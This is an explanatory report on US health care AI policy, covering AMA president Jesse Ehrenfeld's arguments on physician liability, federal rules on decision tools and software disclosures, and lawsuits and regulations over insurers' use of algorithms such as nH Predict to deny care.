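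HHS issued the final rule in April 2024. It replaced the term "clinical algorithms" with "patient care decision support tools," which better describes the range of tools covered, according to Manatt's *HHS Finalizes Antidiscrimination Rules On Patient Care Decision Tools, Including AI*. These tools can include paper flowcharts. The rule kept the ban on discrimination and added a requirement that organizations make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, sex or another protected trait as an input. Organizations must then make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from each tool they identify.

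HHS said it would consider four factors in judging whether those efforts were reasonable: the organization's size and resources, whether it had used the tool as the developer intended, what the developer had disclosed about possible discrimination, and whether the organization had a process for evaluating its tools. A small practice that asked sensible questions but got poor answers would therefore have a defense.

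That may be why Ehrenfeld called the final rule "significantly more permissive" in *For health AI to work, physicians and patients have to trust it*. He still found it concerning because it gave physicians new duties and exposed them to penalties. By then, probably mid-2024, he had dropped the claim that physicians would be solely liable.

The provisions on decision tools took effect on May 1, 2025, according to McDermott Will & Emery's *Section 1557 Patient Care Decision Support Tools*. They were apparently still in force in autumn 2026, when another federal office cited the nondiscrimination rule as a reason to drop its own AI requirements.

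### What a physician needs to know

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology certifies electronic health record (EHR) software. In 2023 it proposed a rule, HTI-1, that would make EHR companies disclose how the predictive tools in their products worked. Ehrenfeld supported the rule. He told TechNation that physicians were getting very little information about how AI was trained or how it used patients' records. They wanted to know whether a tool was effective, valid and safe, what its limits were, how it protected privacy and how its makers had dealt with bias.

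Disclosure matters to Ehrenfeld's liability argument because physicians can reasonably be held responsible for trusting a tool only if they have some way to judge it. A model trained on data from adults may be useless for children, and a physician using it may see no sign of that. In his column, Ehrenfeld warned physicians that relying on AI whose developer had disclosed little would probably increase their own liability risk. He wanted the law to require disclosure where possible.

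ONC finalized the HTI-1 rule in December 2023. Under it, from January 2025, users of certified software could look up 31 facts about each predictive tool the software offered, as Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) describes. These included who built and paid for the tool, its intended patients, its training data, its known risks, how well it performed and how the developer would monitor it. Developers also had to manage the tool's risks.

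Ehrenfeld complained in his column of a "lack of transparency requirements for these tools" but did not mention HTI-1, which ONC had finished months earlier. His complaint was still partly fair, because HTI-1 had not yet taken effect and covered only tools "supplied as part of certified health IT," in the words of Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026). It would probably not have covered an algorithm that a hospital bought from another company and installed itself, as in Ehrenfeld's example.

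The disclosures will end after about two years. In October 2026 ONC finalized HTI-5, a rule that removes both the 31 facts and the duty to manage risk, effective December 28. ONC had proposed dropping 34 of its 60 certification criteria and dropped only 14, but it kept its proposal to remove the AI requirements. It argued that clinicians rarely opened the disclosures during care and that the paperwork discouraged investment. It also said that the safety of algorithms fell under the FDA and the nondiscrimination rule.

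ONC is probably right about clinicians, since a physician treating a patient has no time to read about a model's training data. But most commenters on the proposal opposed the change, and some pointed out that the real readers were the hospital staff who choose and check software. Ehrenfeld wanted to place more of the liability on these implementers. They can still demand the information in a contract. A large health system may well get it, but a practice with three doctors has much less bargaining power.

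HTI-5 also makes the Section 1557 rule harder to comply with, because hospitals and practices must still try to find out which of their tools use race or sex as an input, but EHR companies will no longer have to tell them. Ehrenfeld's objection to the Section 1557 rule is therefore stronger now than when he made it.

### The FDA and the executive order

Before he became AMA president, Ehrenfeld set out his views on the FDA at a forum on device regulation at the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. Lubell reported in *As health care AI advances rapidly, what role for regulators?* that Ehrenfeld thought the system for regulating hardware was poorly suited to AI. Unlike a pacemaker, which stays much the same after approval, a program can change with each update. Ehrenfeld supported the FDA's plan to follow software from development into use. He wanted only clinically validated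 tools on the market, but without excessive burdens on developers. In the AMA interview, he approved of stricter treatment for AI that makes a diagnosis or recommends a treatment, especially if it keeps learning.

Jeffrey Shuren, the FDA's head of devices, was less confident in the agency's capacity, telling the forum that the agency was unlikely ever to have enough staff to evaluate every medical algorithm. He suggested using accredited outside bodies. The FDA also oversees only software that counts as a medical device, which excludes many of the tools inside an EHR. Ehrenfeld worried about those unregulated tools, and the HTI-1 rule covered some of them.

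In November 2026 the FDA was still considering whether AI devices needed a new framework. AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, was urging it to keep its current approach for generative AI and to avoid monitoring requirements that aren't based on a product's actual risk. Ehrenfeld had also wanted oversight in proportion to risk, but he had said that the existing approach did not work.

Ehrenfeld was right that President Biden's executive order could not substitute for regulation. Biden directed HHS in the order to ensure that health care used AI safely, but a later president could rescind it, as Donald Trump did in January 2025. Formal rules have proved only somewhat more durable. The Section 1557 provisions survived the change of administration, while HTI-1's disclosure requirements took longer to undo because ONC had to propose the change and consider public comments.

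### The licensed person in the room

Some health technology companies reject Ehrenfeld's argument. Politico reported that they compare diagnostic software to GPS, which gives directions but leaves the driver to stay on the road. C.K. Wang, a physician and chief medical officer of the health data company COTA, said that only one person in the room has a license and that he accepts liability for decisions made under his own license.

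The AMA's use of the term "augmented intelligence" supports the argument that physicians should be liable for errors involving AI. If AI supports a physician's judgment, then the physician made the decision and should answer for the result. The AMA cannot easily argue that physicians must make the final decision but bear no responsibility for it.

Ehrenfeld's best reply is his own example. A driver knows that the GPS is on and can see the road, but a physician who doesn't know that an algorithm has sorted the patients cannot correct for it. Physicians may also be unable to check a recommendation they can see. The AMA has since described cases in which AI suggests a plausible treatment from incomplete laboratory results that the physician cannot verify. This reply covers hidden tools and hidden inputs, but it does not excuse a physician who had the relevant facts and accepted a bad suggestion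 without thinking.

Physicians can also face legal trouble for disagreeing with AI. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a study in which Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues gave mock juries two cases where a radiologist had missed something on a scan. When AI had flagged the problem and the radiologist had disagreed, 72.9 percent of jurors sided with the patient in the brain bleed case and 78.7 percent in the lung cancer case. Both figures were higher than when the AI had also missed the problem.

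In simulated cases, fewer jurors ruled against the radiologist after learning how often the AI was wrong. Real juries hear far more evidence, but the result gives physicians a practical reason to want developers to publish error rates, because a jury that assumes the software is always right will see any disagreement with it as negligence. Bernstein worries that radiologists will order unnecessary scans to protect themselves.

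Sean Domnick, then president of the American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, raised a different objection. He told Politico that when people receive "absolution from responsibility," ordinary people bear the consequences. He also feared that AI would make it easier for doctors to "just click, click, click." Moving liability from the physician to the developer answers the first concern if the patient can win against the developer, which the Alabama case suggests is far from certain. Protecting physicians before establishing patients' claims against developers could leave injured patients with nobody to sue.

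### Lawsuits and proposals for reform

"We're seeing lawsuits already," Ehrenfeld said at a meeting on doctors' lobbying priorities in early 2024. It is unclear from Politico's quotation which suits he meant. Patients had sued over medical software by then, but malpractice cases centered on AI have remained uncommon. In October 2025, Deepika Srivastava, chief operating officer of the malpractice insurer The Doctors Company, told Medical Economics (2025) that most insurers were seeing only "limited AI-specific claims." A year later, experts told Bettelheim that there were still few precedents on how AI changes liability in a field like radiology.

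Ehrenfeld's remark suggested a wave of lawsuits that had not arrived by late 2026, although nobody appears to have published a reliable count. A small number of suits does not show that the tools rarely cause harm, because claims take years to surface and a patient may never learn that an algorithm was involved.

In a letter to the FDA commissioner, Representative Greg Murphy, a North Carolina Republican and urologist, proposed a "safe harbor" from liability for doctors and the AI products they use if both join a program that tracks patients' outcomes. Such a program could reveal failures that individual lawsuits miss. But the safe harbor would also protect developers from lawsuits, giving them less reason to prevent errors, which is hard to reconcile with Ehrenfeld's principle. When Politico wrote about the idea, Murphy had not introduced a bill and the commissioner had not replied.

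The AMA has since become more specific. Bruce (2026) reports in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* that in October 2026 it published a framework that divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems. The framework also targets indemnification clauses in vendor contracts, which can shift legal costs onto the customer. In November, the AMA called for federal and state laws to shield physicians when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. Hospitals and insurers that require a particular product would be responsible for harmful errors that result.

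A liability shield goes further than Ehrenfeld's 2023 argument. By his principle, a physician who uses a tool as intended but overlooks an obvious sign that it is wrong should bear some of the blame. The AMA also wants to require AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance. This partly answers the trial lawyers, because a patient who wins a suit against a small software company needs the company to be able to pay. At least one developer, Doctronic, has already bought malpractice insurance. It is testing AI-assisted prescription renewals in Utah.

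## Insurers' algorithms and the denial of care

Ehrenfeld was far more suspicious of AI when insurers used it. He wanted hospitals to adopt tools that help physicians, but warned that insurers were using AI to refuse payment for care physicians had ordered. He had good reason to worry, though nobody has yet shown how many denials AI causes.

### How an insurer decides a request

When a physician orders a treatment, someone in the practice checks whether the patient's insurer requires prior authorization for it. If so, the staff send the insurer a request that summarizes the case. The insurer compares the request with its coverage rules, then approves it, denies it or asks for more information. The patient or physician can appeal a denial.

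Software can be used at every step. Epic, a large EHR company, is rolling out a tool that immediately shows doctors whether a procedure needs approval, according to Axios' *Insurer reviews get an automation boost*. The tool does not yet assemble or submit the supporting documents. Insurers can use a program to check a request against the rules. The program can then approve the request, recommend a denial, or mark the request as failing the rules and pass it to a reviewer.

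Insurers also use algorithms to check claims after treatment and to predict how long a patient will need rehabilitation. The best-known lawsuits are mainly about these two uses.

Automatic denial is riskier for patients than automatic approval. When software wrongly approves a request, the insurer pays for something it could have refused, but a wrongful denial leaves the patient to wait, pay or go without. Approval is also easier to automate, because the program only has to recognize clear cases and can leave the rest to a person. Denying a request safely requires ruling out the possibility that information missing from the file could change the answer. Insurers usually can't see the medical record and rely on summaries often prepared by office staff without clinical training, according to Stanford Health Policy's *When AI Algorithms Decide Whether Your Insurance Will Cover Your Care*, which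 describes an article by Michelle Mello and three colleagues.

An insurer can therefore automate approvals and leave denials to people. Ajay Gupta, chief medical officer of a large national payer, said his company was building a tool to do this (Freer, 2023, *Putting the AI in Paid*). This approach protects patients only if the human reviewers judge the remaining cases for themselves.

### The June 2023 policy

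In the week Ehrenfeld took office, the House of Delegates directed the AMA to lobby for more oversight of how insurers use AI to review claims and prior authorization requests. Insurers have no obligation to follow AMA policy. The delegates wanted a thorough and fair process based on clinical criteria, with reviewers who know the service in question and have no incentive to deny care. They also wanted a person to examine the patient's records before any denial, according to Fierce Healthcare's *From AI oversight to noncompete contracts, these issues were top of mind*.

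Ehrenfeld told TechNation that the policy was "straightforward." He said insurers were relying more on AI and that inappropriate use could lead to improper denials. He emphasized clinical criteria, a fair process and keeping "humans in the loop," meaning that a qualified person reviews the AI's output before it takes effect. He did not mention incentives or the examination of records, which are probably the most important parts of the policy.

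ProPublica found that doctors at the insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Although doctors signed off on the denials, they could not have examined patients' records in that time.

Marilyn Heine, the AMA trustee who spoke to the press about the policy, said AI could spare practices some of the manual work. But she thought the real solution was to require prior authorization for fewer services, and Ehrenfeld later argued much the same.

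### What the lawsuits can prove

Patients have sued UnitedHealth, Humana and Cigna. The cases were still in pretrial stages in the summer and early autumn of 2026, and no court had decided whether an algorithm wrongly denied anyone care.

The suits against UnitedHealth and Humana concern their Medicare Advantage plans, which are private plans that deliver Medicare benefits. Both companies used nH Predict, a program from UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth. It predicts how many days of care a patient will need by comparing the patient with a database of about six million others. The lead plaintiff in the UnitedHealth case is the estate of Gene Lokken, who broke his leg and ankle at 91. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died, according to Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New.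 Here’s Where It Actually Stands*. Potter is a former Cigna executive who now campaigns for insurance reform.

The 90 percent error rate that critics often cite for nH Predict comes from the complaint, and is the share of *appealed* denials that were reversed. The complaint also alleges that only about 0.2 percent of patients appealed. People with strong cases are presumably more likely to appeal, so the figure is weak evidence about everyone else's denials. Medicare Advantage plans as a whole overturned 81 percent of appealed denials in 2024, but a federal inspector's report from 2022 found that more than one in ten denied requests apparently met the coverage rules, as Undark's *Will AI Fix Prior Authorization — or Make It Worse?* notes. The inspector's figure is probably a better guide to how often plans wrongly deny care, though it doesn't isolate the effect of AI.

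A more damaging report, by the health news site STAT, described internal documents in which managers set a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1 percent of the days the algorithm projected, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*. UnitedHealth says it uses the tool only as "a guide." If STAT is right, employees had a strong reason to follow its projections even when a patient's physician disagreed.

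The judge in the UnitedHealth case has allowed only the contract claims to proceed. They depend on whether the company kept its written promise that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to produce documents on how nH Predict works and whether its designers meant it to replace physicians' decisions. The *Order* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026) left open whether the tool makes coverage decisions at all. It also cites a Senate report that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The timing supports the plaintiffs, but naviHealth also supplied its own reviewers and care coordinators, so the software may explain only part of the increase.

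On September 1, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota let UnitedHealth amend its answer to the complaint. The company wanted to add a filed-rate defense, according to the *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026). This defense generally bars lawsuits that would undo rates a company has filed with a regulator.

Humana's patients allege that it disciplines employees who depart from nH Predict and pays once an appeal reaches a judge, so nobody gets a final ruling on the tool. In the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Kentucky's *Memorandum Opinion & Order* (2025), the judge allowed claims for breach of contract, breach of the duty of good faith implied in every contract, unjust enrichment and fraud to proceed, at a stage when she had to treat the allegations as true. In July 2026 the plaintiffs had not yet asked permission to sue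 on behalf of a class, according to the same court's *Order* (2026).

The Cigna case concerns PxDx, software that checks whether a procedure matches the patient's diagnosis. Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm." In March 2025 the judge found that three plaintiffs lacked standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. Two named plaintiffs remain. Cigna has produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and both sides proposed October 29 as the date for the plaintiffs to seek class status, according to their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026).

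If the plaintiffs beat UnitedHealth, they will have shown that it broke a promise about who makes its decisions, but not necessarily that nH Predict was inaccurate. An insurer could probably avoid similar claims by describing its software in its plan documents. The public may learn more from the internal documents than from the verdict.

### What the surveys measure

In 2024 the National Association of Insurance Commissioners surveyed 93 large health insurers in 16 states, and 84 percent were using AI for some operational purposes, though not necessarily to deny care.

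The AMA's *Physicians concerned AI increases prior authorization denials*, published in early 2025, reports a survey of physicians' views. Sixty-one percent were concerned that insurers' use of AI was increasing denials. Three-quarters said denials had risen over the previous five years, which is closer to a measurement of denials but relies on memory and doesn't identify a cause.

All the health plans that responded to an industry survey said they do not use AI to deny requests on clinical grounds without a clinician's review, Undark reported. That could be true even if their clinicians spent only a second or two on each case.

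The published denial rates also don't show whether AI leads to more denials. Between 2019 and 2023, Medicare Advantage plans denied fewer than 7 percent of requests, according to figures cited by Stanford Health Policy. KFF found that insurers denied at least one in eight requests in 2025, but it also counted Medicaid and Affordable Care Act marketplace plans, so the two figures don't show that denials increased. To measure AI's effect, researchers would need to compare similar requests decided with and without it. Mello says insurers complain of being vilified but haven't shared the information that would support their case.

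Ehrenfeld's 2023 claim that AI can lead to improper denials is easier to defend than the claim that AI has raised the overall denial rate.

### The progress he claimed

In his farewell speech in June 2024, Ehrenfeld welcomed the news that UnitedHealthcare and Cigna had each cut their prior authorization requirements by at least 20 percent the year before. But in a later AMA survey, only 16 percent of physicians who worked with UnitedHealthcare said the changes had reduced the number of authorizations they completed for it, and the figure for Cigna was the same.

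Both claims can be true. If an insurer drops a fifth of the services on its list, but physicians rarely ordered those services, their workload will barely change. Ehrenfeld's count of requirements is a poor measure of how much relief physicians got.

He also praised a new rule from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, and said "these changes" would save an estimated $15 billion over ten years. CMS forecast the same savings from the rule alone when it issued the rule in January 2024, but Ehrenfeld's wording could also include the insurers' cuts.

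Nobody could have measured the savings by then, because the rule's deadlines for decisions, 72 hours for urgent requests and seven days for others, took effect only in January 2026. Insurers have until January 2027 to provide the data that tools like Epic's rely on.

### "Bots beating the bots"

Ehrenfeld was less pleased with insurers by May 2025, when he spoke at the MedCity INVEST conference in Chicago. He said dozens of companies were building AI to fight denials while insurers used automated tools to deny care. He called this "the bots beating the bots" and thought it would be better to "just reform the underlying process," according to MedCity News' *Why One Leader Is Calling Out Insurers’ Inaction on Prior Authorization*. He said prior authorization had a place but was overused.

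Ehrenfeld sometimes exaggerated. He said insurers had "completely ignored" principles that the AMA had worked out with their medical directors, though a year earlier he had welcomed two insurers' cuts to prior authorization. MedCity News also paraphrases him as saying that prior authorization takes dozens of hours per physician per week. The figure in the AMA's survey was 13 hours, including staff time.

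Physicians use AI to fight denials. Freer reported that Richard Stern, a Dallas rheumatologist, was already drafting appeal letters with ChatGPT in 2023. Such tools may be a wasteful answer to a bad process, but they can help patients while it lasts. Medicare Advantage plans denied 3.2 million requests in 2023, and only about 12 percent of those denials led to an appeal, though more than 80 percent of the appeals succeeded. If AI makes appealing easier, more patients will get care they are entitled to, and insurers will have less to gain from unjustified denials.

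Mello and her colleagues also argue that, since insurers approve most requests, software could approve the clear ones at once and leave human reviewers more time for difficult cases. They say it could help a physician's staff find the right details in the record, which would prevent denials caused by incomplete paperwork.

Ehrenfeld could reply that if an insurer approves nearly every request for a service, it should stop requiring prior authorization for it. That argument is strong for many routine services but weaker where physicians overuse a treatment. Automation may also encourage the reform he wants. Sarah Dencker, an executive at the Wisconsin insurer Network Health, told Axios that preparing for the new technology leads insurers to reconsider whether a service still needs prior authorization. Insurers say they cut prior authorizations by 11 percent between June 2025 and April 2026,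 but it is unclear whether they now deny a smaller share of requests.

### Rules on human review

In February 2024, while Ehrenfeld was president, CMS told Medicare Advantage insurers in a memo that an algorithm may assist with a decision but cannot be the sole basis for denying care, GZERO Media reported.

Some states have gone further. Since January 2025, California has required a licensed physician or another qualified professional to make any denial based on medical necessity. Since July 2026, Arizona has required a medical director to review such denials individually, using independent judgment.

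State laws can't protect everyone. Federal law largely exempts employers from state insurance rules if they pay their workers' medical costs themselves. State laws may not protect Medicare Advantage patients either. The judge in the Humana case dismissed a claim under North Carolina's unfair competition law because federal rules already govern how these plans decide claims. A state law on human review could be blocked for the same reason.

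Requiring a human reviewer achieves little if the reviewer has no time to disagree with the software or is penalized for it. Mello and her colleagues warn that insurers' reviewers may lack the time, expertise and incentives to review cases well. Cigna's doctors apparently lacked the time, and naviHealth's 1 percent target, if STAT described it correctly, penalized disagreement. Regulators could test whether review is real by asking how long reviewers spend on each case and how often they overrule the software. They would also need to check a sample of the denials, because reviewers may rarely overrule the software simply because it is accurate.

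### Medicare's own trial

In January 2026, CMS began testing AI-assisted prior authorization in traditional Medicare, which had rarely required any. The program, WISeR, operates in six states and covers more than a dozen procedures, including spinal steroid injections and electrical nerve stimulators. CMS chose services it considers vulnerable to fraud or waste. It has a reasonable case for checking them, because traditional Medicare pays for each service, which can encourage physicians to order too many. Even a critical article, *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden?* (Yaver, 2026), acknowledges that argument.

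Private technology companies review the requests, and a human clinician must review every denial. But the companies earn a share of the savings from requests that do not result in a paid claim, according to Hanson in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*. AMA delegates had opposed this kind of incentive in 2023. CMS tries to counter the incentive by lowering the pay of companies that score badly on quality, and a company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins an appeal. If patients appealed as rarely as they do in Medicare Advantage, and won as often, only about one denial in ten would be reversed, and the companies would keep their payments for the rest.

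The trial started badly. In February, CMS told the New Jersey contractor that 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days, although the company was supposed to decide within three. It also questioned the Washington contractor about patterns in its denials. In an April survey of 16 Washington hospitals, approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures that patients used to have within about two weeks.

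The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained CMS's letters by suing the agency. Cohen (2026) wrote in the group's *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* that an earlier batch included reports of patient harm. Hanson points out that the letters do not establish anyone lost necessary care. The New Jersey company took responsibility for its backlog and said it had fixed most of the causes.

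In July, Senate Republicans defeated an attempt to end the program, according to *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot* (Olsen, 2026). The Republican-led House Appropriations Committee had voted a month earlier to cut off the program's funding, but that bill stalled. The stopgap law that now funds the government expires on December 11, 2026, and Congress could use the next spending bill to end the program.
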